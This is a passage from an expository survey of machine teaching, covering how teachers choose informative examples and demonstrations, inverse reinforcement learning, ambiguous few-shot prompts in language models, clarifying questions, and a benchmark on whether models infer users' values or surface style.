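The teacher's examples also helped people a little. Forty people who saw its pairs classified 76% of new pictures correctly, compared with 71% for 40 people who saw random pairs. In another task, the concept was a set of lines clustered around two different lengths. People who saw the teacher's examples learned 18% of these concepts, and those who saw random examples learned 8%. Milli and colleagues think many participants expected a single cluster, unlike the student the teacher had chosen its examples for, and so assumed that lines of intermediate length belonged too.

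Language models can adapt what they teach to what a student seems to know. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 on a task that earlier research had used with people. A student moves down a network of circles, collecting the points in each one, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the student's route, and can reveal one connection. A careful teacher infers from the route which connections the student doesn't know. A simpler strategy is to reveal a connection between circles with many points, whether or not the student already knows it.

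Most models' choices matched an ideal Bayesian teacher's better than they matched any simpler strategy. People were more divided, and while one group reasoned about the student, another used shortcuts. People had taught better when, before choosing a connection to reveal, they marked the ones the student probably didn't know, and the benefit lasted after they stopped marking them. The models also marked sensible connections, but this did not reliably improve their later teaching and sometimes made it worse.

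The task differs from teaching a concept by example because the teacher simply tells the student a fact. Harootonian and colleagues also point out that a model could match the ideal teacher without representing what the student knows, if it had learned a good enough rule for mapping routes to answers. They propose testing this with networks on which such a rule fails, and with students who don't choose the best route they know.

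## Demonstrating a goal and merely pursuing it

A demonstration can also be unlabelled behaviour. A household robot might watch someone load a dishwasher and have to work out what the person cares about, so that it can do the job with different dishes. One method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns points to situations, and the machine learns to collect as many points as possible. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem of finding the reward function behind someone's behaviour. The learner's hypotheses are now reward functions, and a demonstration is evidence against any that would have led the person to act differently.

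Efficient behaviour may rule out very few of them. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) illustrates this with a grid of six cells, much like the one below. A person walks to the exit one cell at a time, and every cell except the exit and the grey one is white.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | exit | grey | start A |
| Bottom | white | white | start B |

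Suppose a person loses w points for entering a white cell and g points for entering the grey cell. If she starts at B and walks along the bottom row, she enters two white cells before the exit. She could have reached the exit in the same number of steps through one white cell and the grey one. Her path therefore shows only that g is at least as large as w. She may hate the grey cell, or she may not care about it and have picked one of several equally good routes.

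Someone who starts at A and avoids the grey cell has to go down, along the bottom and up again, entering three white cells instead of one grey one. This path shows that g is at least 3w. Both people took the best route from where they started, but only the path from A shows that avoiding the grey cell is worth a detour.

No path on this grid can show whether g is 4w or 100w, because both values lead to the same behaviour from every cell. They would lead to different behaviour on a larger grid with a ten-cell detour. A reward of zero everywhere is also a solution, but a trivial one, because it makes every path equally good. Brown and Niekum therefore ask only that the learner find a nontrivial reward that produces the right behaviour on the grid in question.

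The Bayesian version of the method allows for mistakes. If j is the path, made up of an action a in each state s, the learner calculates:

P(R | j) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a | s, R), with P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a and does as well as possible afterwards, and λ sets how often she chooses a worse action. The formula assumes that she is simply pursuing the reward and would take the same path if nobody were watching.

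### Showing and doing

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people change their path when someone is learning from them. Their model of a teacher uses Shafto and colleagues' equation, with paths as the examples and reward functions as the concepts.

Suppose a person starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid with two rows and three columns, and the possible goals are the two top corners. She can reach the left corner by going left and then up, or up and then left. The routes are equally short, but a person heading for the right corner would make two wrong steps by following the first route and only one by following the second. Going left first is therefore slightly better evidence that the left corner is the goal, and the model predicts that a teacher will prefer it.

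In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a larger grid with three possible goals. Everyone knew which goal held the reward. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, while others had to show a partner where it was and earned a bonus if the partner succeeded. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people showing a partner took the more informative route in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but the people showing a partner swerved more on the way to it. Ho and colleagues suggest they did this to make it clear that they were then heading straight for the goal.

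The second experiment had a more complex reward. A yellow tile ended the round and earned points, and white tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or cost two points, which makes eight possible reward functions. All 58 participants analyzed knew which colours were safe, and they all earned points for their own route. Half also knew that another person would watch the route and then use what they learned from it on a different grid.

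The people who were just doing the task went efficiently to the yellow tile. Those who were showing visited a wider variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours. They returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. The two groups won about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose them any points. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much people would give up to teach.

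The teaching model was a better fit than a standard model of efficient planning for the routes of people who were demonstrating the task. The planning model was a better fit for the routes of people who were just doing it, even though the teaching model's four adjustable parameters give it an advantage over the planning model, which has only one.

Ho and colleagues also gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are only pursuing the reward. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the routes of people who were demonstrating the goal than from those of people who were only pursuing it.

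### Why a teaching path may be less efficient

Someone teaching a child to tie shoelaces moves slowly, exaggerates and repeats the difficult part. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) says the teacher does this because she wants both to get the shoe tied and to change what the child believes. A learner that expects efficient behaviour could conclude that the teacher likes tying shoes slowly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns designers to expect users to depart from expert behaviour to communicate what they want.

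Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, put both aims into one formula. At each step, the demonstrator receives:

ordinary reward + κ × (observer's new belief in the true reward function − observer's old belief)

The number κ sets how much she cares about informing the observer. Suppose a detour would lower her score by two points and raise the observer's belief from 50% to 90%. The detour is worth taking if κ is greater than 5, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. If steps don't lower her score, any path that makes the observer more certain is worth taking, which explains why she loops on safe tiles. Looping stops being worthwhile when it no longer changes the observer's belief.

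Ho and colleagues then showed new participants one route each from the 464 in the coloured-tile experiment and asked them which colours were safe. Some were told that whoever made the route was trying to show them the safe colours, whether or not this was true. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for routes made in order to teach as for the other routes. Being told that the person was teaching raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14, which was barely significant.

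The instruction did not detectably help more when the demonstrator was really teaching. If it worked by getting people to reason about a teacher's choices, it should have helped mainly in those cases. It may instead have made people pay closer attention.

### Selecting the fewest demonstrations

A teacher who knows the reward function can calculate which paths reveal the most about it. Most methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the kinds of terrain on a map. If w is the list of weights and μ(s, a) is how much of each feature the person expects to encounter after taking action a in state s, then choosing a over b tells the learner that:

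w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

In the six-cell grid, the path from A gives g ≥ 3w in this way. Every choice rules out part of the space of possible weights, and the teacher wants to rule out as much of it as possible with few paths.

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, estimate how large a range of reward weights remains possible by drawing weights at random and counting how many fit the demonstrations so far. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the path that leaves the fewest. In one task, a robot had to reach a star, and dark ground used more battery power than light ground. The algorithm chose a single path, starting where a long route over light ground was only just better than a short one over dark ground. From a start where one route is obviously better, almost any weights would produce the same choice.

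These starting points are boundary examples. Learners given random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well in two of the tasks, and about eight times as many in two tasks with a pair of possible targets.

People seldom found the best starting points themselves. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to teach one of the four tasks by clicking on a starting square, from which the program drew the best path. Five of the 40 people without guidance chose an optimal set of demonstrations. The other 40 read that a good path shows every kind of terrain and includes a choice between reasonable alternatives, and 17 of them chose an optimal set. Common mistakes were assuming that the longest path is the most informative and starting very close to the goal. The guidance reduced the learner's average uncertainty in all four tasks, though the difference was statistically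 significant in only one.

Brown and Niekum found a flaw in measuring the volume of reward weights that still fit the demonstrations. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, those weights lie on a flat surface, which has no volume. The algorithm then stops, even though the surface may contain many different rewards.

Their own algorithm first lists the inequalities that define the set of rewards leading to the teacher's behaviour, and removes the redundant ones. It then repeatedly adds the path that establishes the most inequalities not yet covered, which is the greedy method for set cover. They compared the two methods on 20 random grids with eight features, using single choices as demonstrations.

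| Method | Choices demonstrated | Wrong actions after learning | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 random weights | 5.2 | 31% | 9 minutes |
| Volume, 10 million random weights | 8.5 | 19% | 2.9 hours |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The volume method used fewer demonstrations because it stopped too early. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) applies the same greedy method, with a similar guarantee, to a learner that copies actions without inferring a reward.

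### Programs that make their goals recognizable

These algorithms need a list of inequalities or a large sample of possible weights. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained a simulated robot to teach without either in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*. Suppose a red and a green block lie next to each other, a blue block lies farther away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. Moving the blue block to the green one would also put it near the red one, so the learner couldn't tell which pair mattered. Moving the green block to the blue one leaves only the intended pair together.

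The simulated robots arranged three blocks into 35 possible configurations. The ordinary teacher earned a reward only for reaching the goal. The other teacher also earned a reward whenever it could infer its goal from its own movements using Bayes' rule. When one arrangement could satisfy two goals, the ordinary teacher gave ambiguous demonstrations 64% of the time and the other teacher 9%.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave half the learners the same kind of extra reward. Every learner guessed the goal of each demonstration, was told whether the guess was right, and also practised on its own. The table shows the share of goals each learner identified multiplied by the share it could reach.

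| Extra reward for | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Teacher only | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Learner only | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. The learner interpreted each demonstration by working out which goal would have led it to act that way itself, and the extra reward made its own behaviour for different goals easier to tell apart. It did not have to assume that anyone had chosen the demonstrations to help it. This method may work less well with a human teacher, whose movements could differ much more from the robot's.

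### When the person is not teaching

Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes the demonstrator is teaching. It gives a reward function less weight if a teacher with that reward could have chosen a more informative path. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned faster than a standard Bayesian learner. However, the demonstrations came from the same algorithm that the learner used to judge what a good teacher would do, so its assumption about the teacher was correct.

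Milli and Dragan compared two robots using routes from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. The robot that assumed people were teaching had no advantage, partly because some of the people asked to teach hardly did so. When Milli and Dragan checked which model best described each person, the reward-pursuing model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were simply pursuing the reward, while the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach.

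In simulations where the other 30% simply pursued the reward, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. But at 90%, the robot that assumed teaching would still have been the more accurate of the two, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

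A more accurate model of people won't necessarily help. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small numerical example, adapted here to pedestrians. Suppose three people walk to a library, two by the river and one along Market Street. Six walk to a station, two along Market Street and four by the ring road. One robot correctly believes that a third of the people going to the station use Market Street. Another believes that two-thirds do, and the observed routes are only a quarter as probable under its model as under the first robot's.

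Both robots start by treating the two destinations as equally likely. When someone appears on Market Street, the accurate robot still gives each a probability of 1/2, while the inaccurate one gives the station 2/3. Two of the three people on Market Street were going to the station, so the inaccurate robot's estimate is better. It overestimates how many station-goers use Market Street and underestimates how many people are going to the station, and these two mistakes cancel out. With the right prior, the accurate robot would also have given the station 2/3.

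### When the person has a different picture of the task

A learner can also go wrong by assuming that the person knows what it knows. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine Alice, who prefers a bakery's coffee to a fast-food restaurant's. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through another building. She doesn't realize that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A learner that knows it is unlocked and assumes she does too will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

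Rane and colleagues propose that the learner infer the person's reward and understanding of the task together. They tested this on grids containing blocks with passages through them. One simulated demonstrator did not notice the passages. It could reach its preferred goal without them in only one of three grids, and went to the other goal in the remaining two. The standard learner confidently inferred that the demonstrator preferred the goal it had visited more often. The learner that considered whether the demonstrator had noticed the passages inferred the preference correctly, because a demonstrator who preferred the less-visited goal but missed the passages would behave this way in all three grids.

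The only grid in which both goals were accessible made this inference possible. More grids with the preferred goal blocked would have given no further information about the preference, but the standard learner would have counted them as more evidence for the wrong goal.

Ignoring the person's picture of the task can lead to a large loss when the learner plans far ahead. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on this loss proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is how much the next step's reward counts compared with the present one. It equals 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99. The limit also grows with the size of the rewards and the difference between the real task and the person's picture of it.

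People did fairly well at the same problem. When the demonstrator didn't notice the passages and couldn't always reach its favourite goal, 70% of the 100 participants identified its preference. At least 98% were right in each of the three easier cases. However, the instructions had told participants that some people might not notice the passages, and the successful learner also had this possibility built in. Outside the laboratory, nobody can list everything a person might have overlooked, and if a learner allows for every possible mistaken belief, almost any behaviour becomes compatible with almost any preference.

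### Training people to teach robots

A developer can train the people who give demonstrations instead of building a learner that allows for unhelpful ones. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, did this with 20 novices and a small robot arm. The novices used a slider to give a reward to each of eight randomly drawn combinations of a position and a movement, rather than demonstrating movements themselves. Eight was the fewest from which the robot could learn the skill.

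Rewards are hard to give correctly. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that people don't use rewards as quantities for a learner to maximize, although a standard algorithm interprets them that way. In Sun and colleagues' task, the correct reward depended on the arm's distance from the target and the size of the movement, but not on its direction. The formula discouraged large movements to avoid damaging the robot, so a large movement that hit the target could earn the lowest possible reward.

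Half the novices practised with the correct reward shown next to their own, in exercises that varied one factor at a time. Afterwards, without this help, their rewards for reaching a point were 83% closer to the correct ones than before, and the robot's error fell by 89%. The novices who practised without seeing the correct rewards did not improve significantly.

Sun and colleagues then tested a skill that the training had not covered, reaching a line instead of a point. The trained group's rewards were 64% closer to the correct ones. The robot's error fell by 70%, but with only ten people in the group this could easily have been chance (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest that several movements earn the same total reward in this task, so better rewards don't necessarily bring the robot closer to the one they measured it against.

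## Which rule a language model adopts when its examples fit two

People who put a few demonstrations in a prompt are also teaching, and they seldom check which other rules their demonstrations fit. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a test of how language models respond to prompts whose demonstrations fit more than one rule. Each sentence in the test has two features, and either could determine whether its label is X or Y.

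| Sentence | Subject | Place | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hawk is in the canyon. | animal | outdoors | X |
| The director is in the museum. | human | indoors | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow. | human | outdoors | ? |

The hawk and the director are confounded examples, meaning they fit both rules. The hiker is an X if X means "outdoors" but a Y if X means "animal". AmbiBench has three pairs of features like this one, and each of the six features is a task. The second pair is the pronoun (he or she) and whether the leader is religious or secular. The third is whether the sentence uses a proper name or a job title and whether its verb is negated.

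### How many random examples it takes

In one experiment, Tamkin and colleagues chose both features at random for every sentence, with even odds. A learner that doesn't know what the letters mean starts with four possible rules: X for animals, X for humans, X for outdoors and X for indoors. One labelled sentence always leaves two of them, one about each feature. After the sentence about the hawk, the two are X for animals and X for outdoors.

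The next sentence separates these two rules only if it changes exactly one feature. If it changes neither, both rules give the same letter as before, and if it changes both, both rules switch to the other letter. Half of all sentences change exactly one feature, so each example after the first has an even chance of leaving both features in play:

P(both features still fit after n examples) = (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = 2¹⁻ⁿ

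The probability is 1/2 after two examples, 1/16 after five and about one in 500,000 after twenty. Identifying the feature takes three random examples on average.

A teacher who chooses the examples needs only two, such as the hawk in the canyon and the same hawk in the museum. If the labels differ, the rule depends on the place, and if they match, it depends on the subject. The teaching dimension of these four rules is therefore two. But if she always puts animals outdoors and humans indoors, no number of examples will show whether the rule depends on the place or the subject.

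### People and models on the same test

Tamkin and colleagues first tested the effect of instructions. They showed each model two confounded examples and then a sentence for which the two features gave different answers, like the one about the hiker. One version of the instruction named the feature that mattered, and the other replaced its name with "[category withheld]". Each model received 720 prompts with each version.

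When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, though only 33 people took this version, five or six per task. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, very large models also trained with human feedback, came close. Large models without that training and smaller models with it did poorly.

When the instruction withheld the feature, the prompt gave no way to identify the right answer, and people and many of the models scored about 50%. The exception was negation, where people scored 100%, apparently because they found a "not" so noticeable that they assumed it determined the answer. The same assumption would give the wrong answer every time in the paired task, where the answer depends on the proper name.

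The other experiment tested learning from examples alone. Models and 96 people labelled 20 random sentences one after another and saw the correct answer after each. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people, who did about as well as much weaker models. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman, since the participants may have been tired or distracted by the end.

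They also compared everyone with an ideal learner, which guesses at random until the examples identify the feature and then makes no mistakes. On average, it is right 75% of the time after two examples and 94% after four. Every model fell considerably short of it. (A learner that used everything it knew would do better still. The two remaining rules agree about half of all new sentences, so it would already be right 75% of the time after one example.)

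A model that sorted the sentences well often couldn't name the feature it was using, so asking it which rule it had learned was not a reliable check. After 20 examples, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could sometimes name the withheld category when it was religious leaders or proper names, but they did poorly on the other four.

### Practice with ambiguous prompts

OpenAI had trained its best models to follow instructions, so it was odd that they were also the best at learning from examples. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the models' training had included unclear instructions followed by examples that clarified them. To test this, they fine-tuned davinci, a large model without the feedback training, on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks. Each prompt contained 4 to 20 examples in which both features varied.

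They then tested the fine-tuned model on the remaining two tasks, whose features had not appeared in the fine-tuning. It now performed as well as text-davinci-002, and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. The result was the same whichever two tasks they held out.

A control model learned from similar sentences, but only one feature varied within each prompt. For instance, a prompt might include both humans and animals, but only indoor places. This model did not improve at all. In its training, the label always depended on the one feature that varied, so the model never had to learn which of two varying features mattered.

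This makes the explanation plausible, although OpenAI had not released the training data needed to confirm it. The test tasks also closely resembled the training tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the skill would carry over to less artificial prompts.

Less artificial prompts can be ambiguous by accident. Tamkin and colleagues imagined an employee who uses text-davinci-002 to write commands that create storage on Amazon's cloud service. Her two demonstrations both involve people with Japanese names and a server region in Japan. If the next request is for someone called Margaret Richards, the model could keep the Japanese region or pick another. It picked another region far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. The employee could easily overlook the changed region in a long command. Adding one demonstration with a name of the same origin as the new name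 nearly eliminated the problem for other names of that origin.

### The features that models prefer

AmbiBench measures how well a model finds the right feature once the examples identify it. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which feature a model uses when the examples fit two. They gave davinci and text-davinci-002 sets of 16 demonstrations, in random order because order can also affect the answers. In one set, eight positive film reviews were labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews were labelled 0, so a model could sort them by sentiment or by topic. The test cases were reviews on which these two rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

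Both davinci and text-davinci-002 strongly preferred sentiment to nearly everything Si and colleagues paired it with, including the length of the review and whether it contained the word "food". With online comments that were either toxic or harmless, neither model had a clear preference. When the task was to compare two texts, for example to decide whether one sentence follows from another, davinci tended to rely on superficial features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 relied on meaning.

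A model's preference for meaning is helpful unless the user wants it to follow the other rule. Si and colleagues therefore changed the prompts to steer the models towards the less usual feature in each pair, such as length. The table shows how often the models then followed that feature, averaged over all tasks.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 31% |
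| Labels that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 63% | 55% |
| An instruction | 45% | 55% |
| An explanation after each example | 61% | 64% |
| Disambiguating examples | 66% | 52% |

The figure in the last row is surprisingly low. Eight of the 16 demonstrations now contradicted the rival rule, yet text-davinci-002 followed the intended rule only about half the time. Even a Bayesian learner that expected one label in twenty to be wrong would have raised the odds of the intended rule over its rival by a factor of about 17 billion.

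Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognizing a task the model already knows, instead of learning a new one from the examples. This would help explain why their results varied so much between features. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, they tried to get text-davinci-002 to sort by genre instead, separating government documents from fiction. Disambiguating examples raised the share of answers that followed genre from 29% to 66%, and labels that named the genres raised it to over 95%. When they tried to get the model to sort by length, disambiguating examples raised the share only from 27% to 40%, and the labels "short" and "long" did not help at all.

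### Newer models

Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones still have trouble with ambiguous examples. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), Tong, Zeng and Zhang give the examples "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris", which fit both "capital" and "largest city", so the right answer for the USA could be Washington or New York. Adding "Australia → Sydney" rules out "capital". In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), the example "let: let" fits both copying a verb and putting it in the past tense, while "make: made" fits only the past tense.

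Tong and colleagues tested two Qwen models on naming a sport for each country and a person for each company. Some prompts used examples that strongly suggested one rule, such as a country paired with its distinctive national sport, while others used examples that fit several rules. The table shows accuracy with eight examples.

| Task | Model | Ambiguous examples | Clear examples |
|---|---|---|---|
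| Sport | Qwen-30B | 16% | 56% |
| Sport | Qwen-235B | 20% | 60% |
| Person | Qwen-30B | 82% | 99% |
| Person | Qwen-235B | 65% | 85% |

The larger model gained about as much from clear examples as the smaller one, so its size did not make the choice of examples less important. But the scores count only the intended answers, so unlike the tests by Si and colleagues, they don't show which other rules the models followed.

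A demonstration can change how a model interprets an unrelated question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the model of that name, describes an ambiguous question in Russian about crows' eggs. With no demonstrations, the model gave the number of eggs. After a demonstration about the year Pushkin was born, it gave the breeding season. After two short demonstrations, it gave the incubation time, which was the intended answer. This is only one question, but the report treats such sensitivity as a fault, even though the model answered correctly after two demonstrations.

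### An example, an instruction or a question

Someone who adds a disambiguating example has to think of the rival rule and label the example correctly, and the labeling can be hard too. In *Choose, Don't Label*, a user called Alice wants a program that blurs every face in her photographs except her own. She edits one photograph as an example, but the result also fits a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling. A system could ask her to edit a more informative photograph, but it might be crowded, and she could easily miss a face.

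Eighteen computer science students tried both this kind of labelling and multiple-choice questions about what the program should do. They gave the right answer to 64% of the labelling tasks and 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions. With image editing, the figures were 58% and 88%.

Stating the rule in an instruction can work where an example fails. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) presents a programming task with an ambiguous description and an example of the correct output. The programs a model wrote all agreed with one another but got the example wrong. When the description included the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", DeepSeek-V3 wrote the correct program every time.

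But the model may misunderstand the instruction. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) give the example of Indian English, in which "please revert" means "please reply", while a model that has read a lot of code may take "revert" to mean "undo". Their Bayesian analysis implies that enough examples can correct such a mistake. If t is a possible task, then:

P(t | prompt) ∝ P(t) × P(instruction | t) × P(example 1 | t) × … × P(example n | t)

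The instruction multiplies the odds between the two tasks only once, however often the user repeats it, while each new example multiplies them again. Suppose a misunderstood word in the instruction favours the wrong task by 1,000 to 1, and each example favours the right one by 2 to 1. Ten examples are then just enough to outweigh the word, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Confounded examples, which fit both tasks equally well, would not help.

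Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B a set of addition problems in which they had replaced every plus sign with a multiplication sign but kept the sums as the answers. The sign strongly affected the model's output when there were few examples, and affected it less as the number of examples grew. When they instead replaced each plus sign with a randomly chosen wrong sign, the effect grew with more examples. A user who consistently uses a word in an unusual way may therefore do less harm than one who keeps changing the wording.

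Examples and instructions both rely on the user to notice the ambiguity, but if the model asks a question, the user only has to answer. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches in a study of 388 people. The topics included which articles a person would like to read and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Some participants described their preferences in writing or labelled existing examples. Others spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions or judging borderline cases it made up. GPT-4 often predicted people's later decisions better after questioning them, and participants reported that this took no more effort. The questions also raised points participants had not thought of.

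A model that asks about everything would be tiresome, so it needs some way to decide which questions are worth asking. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question a, given the conversation so far h, as:

V(a | h) = E[ max over y of E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max over y of E(U(y) | h)

Here o is the user's answer, y is what the assistant then produces, U is how useful y is to the user, and the outer average is over the possible answers. In the cloud storage example, suppose the right region scores 10 points, the wrong one scores 0, and the model assigns equal probability to two regions. It can expect 5 points if it guesses and 10 if it asks, so asking adds 5 points. If it already assigns 95% probability to one region, asking adds only half a point, which may not be worth the user's trouble in answering.

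M R and colleagues trained a small model to ask useful questions about pictures that users wanted it to create. They removed details from full image descriptions and rewarded the model for recovering those details from a simulated user. In a study with 76 people, the trained model helped participants match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

Without such training, models have often failed to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60–80% of the time. But when they had to answer the questions instead, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.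 The gap may be smaller than it looks, because many models also judged clear questions to be ambiguous.

Newer models ask more questions, but they sometimes ask unnecessary ones or too few. In *LHAW* (2026), a test with long tasks and a simulated user, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any. Google's Gemini models asked too few in 31% of theirs.

To ask a useful question, a model has to generate the rival rules. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) had models explicitly consider possible solutions and then choose the question whose answer would best help identify the right one. This worked better than reasoning only about which question to ask. However, *HypoSpace* (2025) found that recent models tend to repeat a few valid explanations when many fit the evidence, and that this gets worse as the number of possible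 explanations grows. A model that does this may miss the rule the user has in mind and so fail to offer it as an option.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar blind spot in five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models carried out 48 computer tasks, sometimes with complete information and sometimes with part of it vague or missing. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks they completed fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some stopped to ask a question and nobody replied. When the restrictions were unclear, they completed almost as many tasks as with complete information, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since a run could fail for breaking a rule that nobody had stated.

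Huang and colleagues then estimated that if someone had answered the models' questions, the models could have completed much of the unfinished work but would still have committed most of the violations. A missing goal is an obvious thing to ask about, but a task can look complete when a restriction is missing. The researchers advise users to state their goals and restrictions explicitly, and developers to have agents ask about unresolved requirements before taking actions that depend on them.

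## Whether models infer a user's values or the style that goes with them

An assistant often has to infer what a user wants from their past choices. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even if it means a longer wait, and all of these doctors are family doctors. The assistant could conclude that the patient wants a say in treatment decisions, or that the patient prefers family doctors. If it concludes that the patient prefers family doctors, it will steer the patient away from specialists who explain things just as well.

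*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example and tests which of the two conclusions language models draw. In every example a model sees, the user chooses the option that combines a particular value with a particular surface feature. The test question then puts the value in one option and the surface feature in the other.

### Choosing a legal assistant

In one scenario, a user chooses between two AI assistants for legal work. One always tries to avoid causing harm and reports back often. The other focuses on correcting past errors and reports only when it has to.

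| | First assistant | Second assistant | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every example | avoids harm, reports often | corrects errors, reports rarely | first |
| Test question | avoids harm, reports rarely | corrects errors, reports often | ? |

The tasks and wording vary between examples, and the two assistants appear in random order. A model that predicts the first assistant in the test question has followed the value, and one that predicts the second has followed the style.

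The benchmark uses eleven values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and making up for past mistakes, and five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as respect for tradition. GPT-4o generated 38 pairs of opposing surface features, such as formal and informal address. Ashkinaze and colleagues used people's ratings to choose 20 pairs that were shallow, applied widely and had no obviously better side. They made 400 combinations of value, surface feature and field of work, and showed each model 5, 20 or 40 examples before a test question.

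Two studies also checked the scenarios with people. In the first, 20 people were told which of two values a user preferred and predicted the user's choice. They picked the option with that value 91% of the time. In the second, 21 people matched descriptions of the intended values and features to the options with 98% accuracy. These results show that people can recognize the values in the text. But neither study asked people to infer a value from the user's choices, as the models had to, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

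### What nine models predicted

On average, the models followed the value in 30% of their answers and the style in the other 70%. The table gives the share of answers that followed the value. The last two columns come from a follow-up with fewer questions.

| Model | Original prompt | Asked to reason first | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
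| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

Every model scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did not do better. In three of five comparisons within the same family, the smaller model followed the value more often, and the average difference was only seven percentage points. All nine models are now several generations old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

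The value itself made more difference. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare, not just the user's) 42% of the time. They followed honesty and self-improvement least often. Ashkinaze and colleagues also had the models rate the values. Models were more likely to follow values they rated as distinctive and less likely to follow ones they rated as common. Each extra point for distinctiveness on a ten-point scale was associated with about 25% higher odds of following the value. A reference to traditional culture or religion probably stands out in a description of a legal or financial assistant, whereas almost any assistant could claim to be honest. The researchers warn that this analysis is exploratory and shows only a correlation.

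### Why forty examples are no better than five

The number of examples hardly mattered. Models followed the value 31% of the time with the fewest examples and 30% of the time with 20 or 40.

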